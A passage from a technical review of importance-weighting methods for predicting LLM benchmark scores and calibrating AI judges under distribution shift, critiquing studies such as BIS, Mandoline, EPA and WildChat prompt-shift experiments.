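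They tested weights with one correction, Platt scaling, which multiplies a judge's log-odds by one constant and adds another. They required the multiplier to be nonnegative, so the correction could not reverse the order of a judge's ratings. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A judge that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

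The method was checked on four artificial shifts built from the records of the 12 open judges. Each shift had 200 source items, 2,000 target items and 30 repetitions per judge. The table compares the Brier scores on the target under these shifts with those under the natural changes of task.

| What changed | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of ratings, strongly | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
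| Mix of ratings, mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Chance of being correct at a given rating | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Task (natural) | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The strong shift was designed so that weighting had to help. Answers that a judge rated below the median were correct with probability 0.75, and those above it with probability 0.25. Platt scaling cannot represent this reversed relation, so at best it gives every answer a similar probability. High ratings were common in the source and low ratings in the target. The unweighted correction was therefore fitted to data in which most answers were wrong, although most of the target answers were right. Estimated weights did as well as the true ones, but the result was still slightly worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5. Small samples may be part of the reason, since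 the 200 source items would have an effective sample size of only about 28 if the original ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Under the mild shift, Platt scaling fitted the relation between ratings and correctness well enough without weights. This result doesn't carry over to an average score, which changes with the mix of answers no matter how well the curve fits.

When the share of correct answers changed, Afrin and Shihab used a different correction, which estimates the new share from unlabelled target ratings. It recovered about a third of the possible improvement, but on the natural changes of task it raised the Brier score by 0.023 compared with the judges' original probabilities. When the chance of being correct at a given rating changed but the mix of ratings did not, the true weights were all 1 and no correction helped.

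Weighting also made no difference under the natural changes of task. Afrin and Shihab list four possible reasons for such a failure: a change in the relation between inputs and correctness, missing overlap, badly estimated weights, and too little data. They argue that the success under the strong shift validates their weighting, which leaves missing overlap in the text features as the likely cause. But that shift affected only one number, the judge's rating, and they had 200 source items. For the natural transfers, they had 24 source questions and had to estimate weights using thousands of possible words and word pairs. The strong shift therefore shows that their weighted fitting works, but it doesn't test the text classifier.

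### Even weights without overlap

The diagnostics for the natural transfers seem to contradict each other. The domain classifier's median AUC of 1.0 suggests that the source and target questions had nothing in common, but the median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24 suggests that they were almost identical.

The AUC and the effective sample size can both be high because the AUC compares source questions with target questions, while the effective sample size depends only on how much the weights vary among source questions. Suppose a classifier trains on 24 source and 16 target questions. It gives half of the source questions an output of 0.30, the other half 0.34, and every target question at least 0.50, so the AUC is 1. The source weights are 0.64 and 0.77, or 0.91 and 1.09 after dividing by their average. The effective sample size is therefore 23.8. A more confident classifier might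 give every source question an output of 0.01. Each weight would then be 0.015 before normalisation and 1 after it, for an effective sample size of 24.

When every source question looks equally unlike the target, the normalised weights are equal and the estimate becomes the unweighted mean. Clipping pushes the estimate further toward that mean. Afrin and Shihab clipped the weights at their 95th percentile, which lowers the two largest of the 24 weights, those of the source questions most similar to the target. An effective sample size of 23.9 means that the standard deviation of the weights was only about 6.5% of their average. Weights that even can change an average of right-or-wrong grades by at most about 0.03.

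The average weight before normalisation, which should be close to 1, can reveal the problem. In the two examples it is 0.71 and 0.015.

A high effective sample size can be misleading even when the weights are exact. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves this for neural samplers, which are models trained to draw examples from a given distribution. If a sampler reproduces one part of the target perfectly and never produces the rest, the effective sample size is the highest possible, however large the missing part is. In one test, it was 99% of the maximum although the sampler missed 87% of the target. The same could happen with a benchmark that had exactly the right mix of topics but was only in English, if 87% of the users wrote in other languages.

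Xu also shows that the average weight has the opposite weakness. It stays at 1 when the source contains every part of the target but in the wrong proportions, although it falls when a part is missing. The effective sample size falls when the proportions are wrong, so an evaluator should look at both.

The effective sample size also does not account for repeated prompts, as *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out. A source set of one prompt copied 1,000 times would have an effective sample size of 1,000.

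In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) encountered this problem with weights on responses. They tried to rank five language model configurations using logged answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their method of stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about as good as guessing. For configurations that differed substantially from the one that produced the logs, only 19–49% of the logged answers were typical of the new configuration.

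Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend measuring this share directly, and not relying on logged answers if it is below 70%. An evaluator who weights prompts could similarly sample target prompts and count the source prompts that resemble each one. This count doesn't depend on the weights, so normalisation and clipping cannot hide a gap in coverage.

### How different the tasks really were

Afrin and Shihab trained their classifier with more word features than texts and without cross-fitting, so it could probably have separated any two groups of questions, whether or not the tasks overlapped. They could have checked this by randomly splitting the 40 questions of a single task into groups of 24 and 16 and training the same classifier to tell them apart. If the AUC were again close to 1, the original AUC would not be evidence of a lack of overlap.

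The small samples can also explain the even weights. The logistic regression penalised large coefficients, and with only 40 short texts this keeps its outputs close to the target's share of the training sample. The weights are then nearly equal whether or not the tasks overlap.

Some pairs of tasks, such as programming and yes-or-no questions, surely had little in common. But BoolQ and StrategyQA both consist of yes-or-no questions, and some of their questions may be about equally hard for a judge even if they share few words. The classifier could not detect such similarities from word counts in a few dozen questions. It also used only the text of the question, although a judge's error depends on the answer too. Afrin and Shihab limit their conclusion to the features they used.

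Other researchers have had more success with smaller sets of features. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* identifies the way text is represented as the main obstacle to using density ratios with AI judges. Its method computes weights from a few structured features that explain the judge's errors. The resulting intervals for judges' scores contain the true value about as often as intended under several kinds of shift.

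*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a controlled shift from easy to hard medical questions. The researchers ranked responses by an automatic factuality score, then put more of the factual ones in the source and more of the doubtful ones in the target. They estimated weights with a simple classifier that used summaries of the factuality score and the lengths of prompts and responses. Weighting brought the method's actual reliability closer to the level it is meant to guarantee. The experiment shows that a few features can be enough if they are the right ones. It doesn't show how to find them, because the features included the score that defined the shift.

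### A second generator and 16 target labels

Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights from the questions, so changing the generator should not have changed the weights. The table shows how much each correction changed the Brier score of the judges' original probabilities and how often it made the score worse. Temperature scaling is a simpler correction, with one constant instead of two.

| Correction | Qwen answers | Made worse | Llama answers | Made worse |
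|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source labels | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |

Weighting improved the result for Llama's answers by 0.009, which is small compared with the width of the weighted result's 95% interval (−0.128 to −0.022). If the improvement is real, it probably comes from a few pairs of tasks with less even weights than the median pair.

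Sixteen target labels helped much more than weighting did. With Platt scaling, they increased the improvement from 0.052 to 0.136 for Qwen's answers. Temperature scaling did almost as well with source labels as with target labels, so much of its advantage came from the choice of correction rather than from the target labels. None of the corrections made the judges very informative. The Brier score for Qwen's answers averaged 0.414 before correction and 0.243 after the best correction, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

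An evaluator who wants an average score could average the 16 target grades. The standard error could be as high as 0.125, so the average could be used to detect a badly wrong prediction but not to compare similar generators.

Afrin and Shihab mainly asked whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts when a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25 for Qwen's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for Llama's. Measuring this difference also requires target labels, so it is not an easy substitute for checking overlap.

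### Properties chosen by the user

*Mandoline* avoids the problem of text features because its weights depend only on slicing functions, which are short functions that users write. Chen and colleagues developed it in 2021 for the classifiers of that time. It fits the weights with an exponential version of KLIEP, which makes the weighted source set match the target on each property the functions measure and on selected pairs of properties.

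A simulation shows the advantage of leaving out irrelevant properties. Chen and colleagues added a feature that had no effect on the score, was present in every target example and was rare in the source. As the feature became rarer in the source, the error of classifier-based weights grew until it exceeded the original difference between the two sets. *Mandoline*'s weights did not depend on the feature because no slicing function used it, and its relative error was 0.01.

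Simple slicing functions make mistakes, so the user can state, separately for source and target, how likely an example is to have the property when the function marks it and when it does not. The method then averages the weight over the two possibilities that the example has the property or lacks it. Suppose a function marks requests for advice in the three-kind example. In the source set, 80% of the marked prompts and 10% of the unmarked ones ask for advice. The correct weights are 2.5 for advice and 0.625 for everything else, so a marked prompt gets 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 2.13 and an unmarked one gets 0.81.

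With these weights, the prediction for generator A is 0.66, compared with 0.56 for a function that makes no mistakes and 0.72 for the unweighted source mean. Knowing the error rates therefore doesn't fix the prediction, because the marked prompts still include some that don't ask for advice, and many requests for advice remain unmarked. If the function makes the same mistakes in both sets, the correction doesn't change the weights, since dividing the target's share of marked prompts by the source's share also gives 2.13. The correction can help when the mistakes differ between the sets, but the user has to know how they differ. In simulations with several noisy slicing functions, Chen and colleagues found that the correction reduced the error.

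They also tested *Mandoline* on images and text. The table shows the average error of the predicted accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Unweighted | Domain classifier | KMM | uLSIF | *Mandoline* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces, more of them blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three possible answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
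| SNLI to MNLI, two possible answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues used controlled shifts in their tests with photos and comments. For the photos, they raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30% and gave *Mandoline* the label "blurry" as its only property. Its error was about a third of the domain classifier's, and they base their claim of errors up to three times smaller than those of standard methods on this result. For the comments, they changed how often the text mentioned groups such as men or women, and the domain classifier did better than *Mandoline*. Replacing the dataset's own labels with simple keyword searches made no real difference to *Mandoline*'s error, which was 0.10 points with the searches. In both tests the user knew exactly what had changed, which is unlikely with real prompts.

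SNLI and MNLI are existing datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, and MNLI covers more kinds of text. Nobody knew the true weights or which properties mattered. Chen and colleagues took the properties from each model's own output, using the answer it chose and how uncertain it was. With two possible answers, all the standard weighting methods did worse than no weighting, while *Mandoline* roughly halved the error. It also ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of models correctly. But computing these properties requires running each model on the target set, and each model needs its own weights.

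In a further test, the SNLI source set included 1% of HANS, a set of deliberately tricky sentence pairs, and the other 99% of HANS was the target. With a single property, *Mandoline* was off by 16.9 points, and adding more properties reduced this to 5.9. A domain classifier based on BERT, an early language model, separated the HANS examples perfectly and was off by only 1.2 points. Perfect separation helped here because the classifier could give nearly all the weight to the HANS examples in the source, which made the prediction close to a plain average over a small labelled sample of the target. Adding the classifier's output as another property reduced *Mandoline*'s error to 0.6 points.

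### Matching every feature in bins

*Mandoline* requires the user to guess which properties have changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (EPA; Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) instead matches every available feature and the evaluated model's output. EPA is a form of entropy balancing. It divides each of these variables into ten bins with similar numbers of examples, then finds the weights closest to equal that give every bin the same share of the weighted source as of the target. With 18 features and the model's output, this makes 19 × 9 = 171 conditions, since the tenth share for each variable follows from the other nine.

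Matching only the average of each feature would not be enough. Suppose half of the target prompts have 100 words and half have 900, while every source prompt has 500. The average lengths match, but the source contains no prompts like those in the target. Grouping prompts into bins by length reveals this difference. Amoukou and colleagues prove that matching a set of features makes the prediction accurate if the features can express every way two models of the relevant type might disagree, and if some model of that type does well on both sets of prompts.

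The experiments tested EPA on tables of data about income, credit and health. Each shift came from splitting a dataset by one feature, such as age above or below the median. The source was the lower half plus a tenth of the upper half, and the target was the rest of the upper half. People above the median therefore make up 9% of the source. Their true weight is 11 and everyone else's is 0, so the correct prediction is the average over that 9%. Repeating this for every feature gave 292 shifts.

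A second experiment also changed the share of positive labels, to 20% of source examples and 50% of target examples, which violates the covariate shift assumption. A third used census data from different states and years. The table shows how far off the predictions were on average for shifts that greatly increased the model's error. Without weights, a prediction would be off by the full increase.

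| Shift | Increase in the model's error | EPA | Domain classifier | KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.11–0.21 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.111 |
| One feature and the labels | 0.27–0.34 | 0.064 | 0.249 | 0.310 |
| Census, other states or years | 0.24–0.34 | 0.055 | 0.167 | not tested |

When only one feature changed, EPA and the domain classifier both corrected most of the error. When the labels changed too, the classifier corrected little of it, as expected when the covariate shift assumption fails. EPA still did fairly well, perhaps because it matches the model's outputs, which tend to rise when positive labels become more common. This works only if the outputs track the labels in both sets.

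One weakness of the comparison is that Amoukou and colleagues used KMM with a linear kernel, which matches only the average of each feature. They also report no error bars for these results, because a full evaluation took about a week for each method. They did not test EPA on text, which they say would first require finding features worth matching. A language model's answer also isn't a single value that can be put in bins, although an evaluator could run the model on the target prompts and record something like its confidence.

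EPA can detect some failures of overlap. If every source prompt has at most 300 words and the target prompts average 500, no weights can make the averages equal. The method then gives all the weight to the longest prompts, which raises the source average only to 300 words. The evaluator should report the remaining gap, because the prediction no longer applies to the target prompts.

But matching one feature at a time can miss a complete lack of overlap. Suppose the source prompts are half long English and half short Polish, and the target prompts are half long Polish and half short English. Both sets are half long and half Polish, so EPA gives every source prompt a weight of 1. The effective sample size is the highest possible and the average weight is 1, even though no target prompt matches any source prompt in both length and language. Matching combinations of features, which Amoukou and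 colleagues suggest for future work, would reveal the problem because the source has no long Polish prompts.

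## Trials that predict one benchmark from another

Researchers can also test importance weighting on two existing benchmarks. They score a model on both, hide its scores on one, and predict the hidden average from the other. The true weights are unknown, so researchers check whether the weighted prediction is closer to the hidden average than the unweighted mean of the visible scores is. When Afrin and Shihab tested transfers among eight tasks, the weights made no difference. Shi and colleagues report much better results predicting average scores on programming benchmarks with a method they call BIS.

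### How BIS computes its weights

BIS first turns each prompt into 768 numbers with the language model BERT. It then fits one density model to the source prompts and another to the target prompts. Both are importance weighted autoencoders, a type of network introduced in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015). An autoencoder compresses an input x into a short code z and reconstructs x from the code. The probability of x is a sum over all possible codes, which is too large to compute, so the network draws K codes and uses the estimate

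log p̂(x) = log( (1/K) Σ p(x, z_k) / q(z_k | x) ),

where p(x, z) is the model's joint density and q(z | x) is the density from which it draws codes for x. On average the estimate is below the model's true log density, and the gap narrows as K grows. With K = 1 the network is an ordinary variational autoencoder. The "importance weights" in its name apply to the codes, not to the prompts.

The weight of a source prompt is its density under the target autoencoder divided by its density under the source autoencoder. BIS lowers every weight above the 90th percentile to that percentile, divides the weights by their sum, and takes the weighted average of the source scores.

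Clipping weights at the 90th percentile can hide poor overlap between the source and target prompts. With 1,140 source prompts, about 114 share the highest weight, so the effective sample size cannot fall below about 114, however different the two sets are. If the original weights differ by many orders of magnitude, the prediction is close to a plain average over those 114 prompts.

### What the two theorems cover

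Shi and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the source distribution covers the target. The proof uses the standard importance-weighting identity and applies to the plain estimate with exact densities. BIS instead estimates the densities, clips the weights and normalises them. Each of these steps can introduce bias, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge for clipping.

Their other theorem allows for errors in the densities. Suppose the two autoencoders' densities have relative errors ε_T(x) and ε_S(x), both much smaller than 1. Each estimated weight is then about 1 + ε_T − ε_S times the true one, and for scores that are never negative,

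error ≤ μ · max |ε_T(x) − ε_S(x)|,

where μ is the source average under the true weights. (The published version omits the absolute value, which the bound needs if every difference is negative.) If μ is 0.3 and both densities are within 5% of the truth at every source prompt, the error is at most 0.03. The bound leaves out the sampling error in μ itself.

Densities that accurate are very hard to obtain for inputs with hundreds of dimensions. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) tested the same kind of estimate on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The estimated log density was lower than the model's own by at least 33 on training images and 187 on new ones. These are natural logarithms, so a shortfall of 33 means the estimated density was too low by a factor of about 10^14. On a simpler black-and-white version of the images, the shortfall was at least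 1, or a factor of 2.7. None of these figures includes the difference between the model and the true distribution of images.

When BIS normalises the weights, a shortfall cancels only if it is the same for every prompt. The two autoencoders are also likely to have different shortfalls, because the source prompts are training examples for one and new to the other. BERT embeddings may be easier to model than pixels, but an error in the log weight that differed by 1 between two prompts would change their relative weights by a factor of 2.7.

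A source prompt unlike anything in the target could also get a large weight, just as a variational autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing gave high densities to handwritten digits in *Likelihood Regret* (2020). Shi and colleagues concede that a few unusual prompts can greatly increase their bound, because the two autoencoders may treat them very differently.

BIS also divides one fitted density by another, which has worked poorly in other tests. The choice of density model had a large effect in the trial. When Shi and colleagues replaced the autoencoders with mixtures of 80 normal distributions, the average error rose to 29 points.

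### One pair of benchmarks

Shi and colleagues collected 2,132 prompts from nine benchmarks and merged them into two sets. One set is BigCodeBench, with 1,140 prompts. The other, which they call Evo, has 992 prompts, with 164 from HumanEval, a hand-written benchmark of small programming tasks, and 828 from EvoEval, a collection derived from HumanEval. Four CodeLlama models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, answered every prompt, and BIS predicted each model's average on each set from its scores on the other. The trial has 8,528 graded answers but only eight predictions for its main metric.

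That metric is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution without running it. Shi and colleagues describe rescaling metrics with different ranges to a 0-to-1 scale, and a point here is 0.01 on that scale. The average error was 1.1 points. For the 7B model only, they also computed pass@1, the share of programs that pass their tests on the first attempt. The pass@1 errors were −2.2 points when BigCodeBench was the source and +2.1 points when Evo was, an average of 2.15 points in absolute value.

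An average error of 1.1 points is impressive only if the unweighted source mean has a clearly larger error. Shi and colleagues do not report that baseline, but three of their comparison methods probably reproduce it. Linear regression, ridge regression and a maximum-entropy model had the same errors, to a tenth of a point, for every language model in both directions. The errors also changed sign when source and target were swapped. The unweighted mean's error would do the same, because it is the source mean minus the target mean. Three methods that had learned something from the prompts would be unlikely to have such similar errors.

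The following table lists these shared errors as those of the unweighted mean, which is an inference. Each error is the prediction minus the true average, in points.

| Model | BigCodeBench to Evo, BIS | Unweighted | Evo to BigCodeBench, BIS | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| 13B | +0.7 | −2.2 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| 34B | +0.3 | −3.4 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| 70B | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
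| Average size | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

On this reading, each model's scores on the two sets differed by at most 3.4 points before weighting, and weighting reduced the average error by about 0.6 points. It reduced the error for the 13B and 34B models and increased it for the 7B and 70B models, in both directions.

BIS looks better at comparing models. When it predicts from BigCodeBench, its errors all lie between +0.3 and +1.1 points, so the predicted difference between any two models is off by at most 0.8 points. Without weights, the predicted difference between the 34B and 70B models would be off by 4.3 points. When BIS predicts from Evo, the largest error in a difference is 1.2 points. However, the published tables are inconsistent about which model had which error. One lists the 7B model's error from BigCodeBench as −1.1 instead of +1.1, which would raise the largest error in a difference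 from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

The pass@1 errors of −2.2 and +2.1 are also nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. So are the errors for a security score based on automatic vulnerability checks, which ranged from −3.7 to −4.0 points in one direction and from +4.0 to +4.3 in the other. The weights may have barely changed these averages, as the covariance formula implies if the scores are unrelated to the weights. The same pattern would appear if the weights had removed the same share of the gap in both directions, and only the missing source means could show which explanation is right.

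The largest errors, up to 10.7 points, were for the length of the generated code. They more likely came from a difference between the two sets that the weights failed to correct than from randomness in the models' choice of words. Shi and colleagues suggest that this randomness affects length more than it affects deeper properties of the code, but it should mostly average out over about a thousand prompts. It also would not make all four models' predictions too low when predicting in one direction and too high in the other.

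### How much the result depends on the settings

Shi and colleagues varied the settings of BIS and report the CodeBLEU errors. The averages below are over the four models and both directions.

| Settings | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings (10 draws per prompt, clipping at the 90th percentile) | 1.1 |
| 5 draws | 1.1 |
| 1, 25, 50 or 100 draws | 1.75–2.5 |
| Four other clipping levels | 2.2–2.8 |
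| 576 features instead of 768 | 1.3 |
| 384 features | 3.9 |
| 192 features | 1.6 |
| 700 prompts in each set | 1.8 |
| 500 prompts in each set | 2.3 |
| 300 prompts in each set | 4.0 |
| 100 prompts in each set | 10.0 |
| No weights (inferred) | 1.75 |

Most alternatives did no better than the inferred unweighted mean. Shi and colleagues picked the 90th percentile after seeing the target errors, and seem to have picked 10 draws the same way. They had no second pair of benchmarks to confirm the choice on. An evaluator with an ungraded target cannot choose settings this way, so the 1.1 points is probably too optimistic for a new pair.

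More draws should give more accurate densities, but the gain from weighting nearly disappeared as the number of draws rose. With 100 draws, the 34B model's errors were −3.1 and +3.1 points, close to the −3.4 and +3.4 without weights. The number of features had no steady effect either. With 384 features, two predictions were off by 9.3 and 10.4 points, but with 192 features none was off by more than 2.2. If lost information had caused the larger errors, reducing the features from 384 to 192 should have increased them further.

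Shi and colleagues list separate results for an importance weighted autoencoder with one draw and an ordinary variational autoencoder, although they say the two are the same. This accidental repetition gives an idea of the noise. The two sets of predictions differ by 1.9 points on average, about three times the apparent gain from weighting. For the 70B model predicted from BigCodeBench, one error is −5.0 points and the other is +0.6. Other settings may have differed between the two runs. If the difference comes from chance in training, eight predictions are far too few to establish a gain of 0.6 points.

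The figures for the other clipping levels may be wrong. In one row, seven of the eight entries match the errors listed for a different metric, an estimate of programming time. A second row has similar values. These rows may have ended up in the wrong table. If so, the trial contains little evidence about how clipping affects CodeBLEU predictions.

With only 100 prompts in each set, the worst error was 17.3 points. Sampling alone would not explain this, because if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the unweighted means of two random samples of 100 prompts differ by only about 3 points. But clipping at the 90th percentile can make the prediction depend on about ten prompts, and an average of ten such scores has a standard error of 6 points. Shi and colleagues recommend using more prompts than they had.

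### Similar prompts with different scores

The merged Evo set could have been a much harder test. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, made EvoEval by having GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval's tasks. Two groups keep each of the 164 tasks but make its description wordier or more concise. Half of the Evo set therefore consists of three versions of the same tasks, so the set has fewer independent prompts than total prompts. The other five groups have 100 prompts each and change the task itself. The table shows the share of prompts that CodeLlama's base models solved.

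| Group | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval originals | 40% | 43% | 52% | 60% |
| Small change to the task | 42% | 38% | 47% | 49% |
| Helper functions supplied | 44% | 48% | 44% | 63% |
| Unusual story or setting | 15% | 24% | 24% | 29% |
| Extra requirements | 10% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| Two tasks combined | 3% | 6% | 11% | 14% |

The unweighted HumanEval score would overestimate success on combined tasks by 37 points for the 7B model and 46 points for the 70B model. The 13B model is slightly ahead of the 34B model on two of the groups, although it is 10 points behind on the originals. Shi and colleagues merged the groups, which reduced nine benchmarks to a single pair. Predicting each group from the others would have tested whether BIS could correct large errors and detect changes in rank.

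Embeddings might not have been enough for that harder test. When Xia and colleagues plotted embeddings of the prompts in two dimensions, the combined tasks and those with extra requirements lay largely in the same region as the originals. If the features used for weighting do not separate these groups, the weights will be nearly equal and the prediction will stay near the HumanEval average. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, and even prompt length would help separate the groups, since the combined tasks are on average almost twice as long as the originals. But no weights could produce a correct prediction unless HumanEval contained some tasks as hard for these models as the combined ones.

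Memorised answers cause a similar problem. Xia and colleagues tested 51 models and found that they scored 24% lower on average on slightly changed tasks than on the 100 originals. The researchers take this as a sign that some models partly remember HumanEval's published solutions. A model can pass a memorised task but fail a new one that reads almost the same, which breaks the assumption that similar prompts get similar scores. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using models older than the benchmarks, but CodeLlama (2023) is newer than HumanEval (2021). They also propose keeping the source benchmark private, which would make its grades more trustworthy.

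Features that describe the skills a question requires might separate such tasks better than a general embedding. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates models' abilities from their answers to one mathematics benchmark and predicts which questions they will answer correctly on another, without importance weights. For 41 models and six ordered pairs of benchmarks, the average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.77 and 0.86. A high AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the average score, because adding the same amount to every prediction changes the predicted average but not the AUC.

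Shi and colleagues describe their two sets as largely similar programming scenarios and do not claim that BIS works for every pair of benchmarks. They leave other programming languages and very different tasks to future work. They warn that a few prompts may dominate the prediction when two benchmarks' prompts barely overlap. They recommend BIS as a low-effort way to screen a planned benchmark before people write its tests, and say it complements conventional grading.

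### From one medical topic to another

In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) tested weighting on comparisons between models instead of average scores. They asked five models (Alpaca, LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4o) 100 questions from each of five medical and biological topics in MMLU. For every question and every pair of models, GPT-4 picked the better answer 100 times, for a total of 500,000 comparisons.

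They assume that each model i has a strength θ_i(x) that depends on the question x, and that its answer beats model j's with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i(x) − θ_j(x)))).

A neural network learns the strengths from the comparisons. The method then averages the difference in strength over a topic and corrects the average with the network's residuals, much as a doubly robust estimate does. It can combine evidence from indirect comparisons, so two models need not have been compared directly.

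To transfer results from clinical knowledge to college medicine, the researchers reduced the questions' embeddings from 256 numbers to six, a size chosen by cross-validation, and estimated the weights with RuLSIF. The weighted results closely matched those from the college medicine comparisons and differed noticeably from the unweighted clinical ones. With medical genetics as the target, the weighted results still differed noticeably from those on the genetics questions. In a plot of the embeddings, the clinical questions overlapped much more with college medicine than with genetics.

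Unlike Shi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues show the unweighted result next to the weighted one, which makes the first transfer better evidence that weighting improved something. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because they report p-values, not errors in the estimated differences. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so uneven weights can raise it even when the estimated difference is correct. Most of the comparisons were also easy, since GPT-4o beat every other model on all five topics, and GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 generally beat the remaining two. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 were harder to rank against each other and differed significantly only in college medicine.

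The p-values probably overstate the certainty too. The formulas treat the 10,000 comparisons for each pair and topic as if each used a new question, but there were only 100 different questions. If the difference in strength varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 questions has a standard error of at least 0.1, however often GPT-4 judges the answers. With 10,000 separate questions, the standard error would fall to 0.01.

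The proof for transfers between topics assumes that the density ratio is known and has an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues say that it extends to estimated ratios when the samples are large enough, but 100 questions per topic is a small sample for estimating a ratio in six dimensions. The failure on genetics could come from poor overlap, from badly estimated weights, or from properties of the questions that the six numbers do not capture. Repeating the transfer with several hundred questions per topic would help separate these causes, because more questions would improve the estimated weights but would not supply missing features or kinds of question that the clinical topic lacks.

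## Tests on prompts from real users

Real users' prompts change without anyone designing the change, as new people arrive, regular users change their habits, and operators replace one model with another. Tests on logged conversations can show whether weighting works under such changes, but nobody knows the true weights, and the target prompts often have no grades to check a prediction against. No study seems to have weighted one generator's grades to match a naturally changed set of users' prompts and then compared the predicted average with grades for those prompts, though existing studies each test part of this.

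### The distance between benchmarks and ordinary use

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations with chatbots. The average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks was 0.18 with TF-IDF features and 0.19 with neural embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between a benchmark prompt and a real query.

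These figures show that the benchmarks are narrow, but not how much of real use they cover. Suppose real queries fall evenly into ten topics, with an average similarity of 0.19 within a topic and 0.04 between topics. A benchmark on just one of the topics has an average similarity to real queries of 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.055. Two random real queries have the same average similarity, so this measure doesn't show that the benchmark lacks nine of the ten topics. Counting the real queries that have a close counterpart in the benchmark would be a better test of overlap.

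Kaur also found that the two benchmarks differed about as much from each other as from the real queries, so pooling them would not produce a sample of ordinary use.

This comparison didn't include any model's answers, so it doesn't show how much a score would change. Kaur points out that a perfect safety score on a benchmark puts no limit on the rate of harm in use without some assumption that links the two distributions. One such assumption is a ceiling on the importance weights. If a model answers all 520 AdvBench prompts safely, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that sort is 0.57%. If covariate shift holds and no weight exceeds 10, the limit for the target distribution is 5.7%. But a ceiling is hard to justify when the benchmark is so narrow.

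LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly represents ordinary use, while deployed models also receive deliberate attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench were designed to resemble real attacks, and they could do so even if they are far from ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they do.

Collections of real prompts are skewed samples too. *MixEval* (2024) found a higher proportion of technical questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, than in general web searches. Benchmarks built from logs keep only some of the prompts. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that WildBench consists of 1,024 challenging tasks selected from more than a million conversations, and that another benchmark, RealClawBench, keeps only tasks whose results a program can check. If a benchmark leaves out easy requests altogether,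 no weights can make it represent them.

### Changes within one collection of conversations

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural changes in the prompts in WildChat, whose makers gave people free access to OpenAI models in return for the use of their conversations. They took the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided these by date, location and type of user, which was based on how early someone first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.

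This gave 192 pairs of training and target sets. For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum compared a model trained on the training set with one trained on other examples from the same period, place or group as the target set. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 target prompts. In all, they trained 81 models from three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The table shows the results for the model trained on the first set. MAUVE compares how often two sets of texts fall into the same clusters of embeddings and is close to 1 when the sets are alike.

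| What differed | Pairs of sets | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE was 0.96 for random samples of the whole collection, so the prompts differed by more than chance. Prompts also differed more as the gap in time grew, and the model with older training data lost more often.

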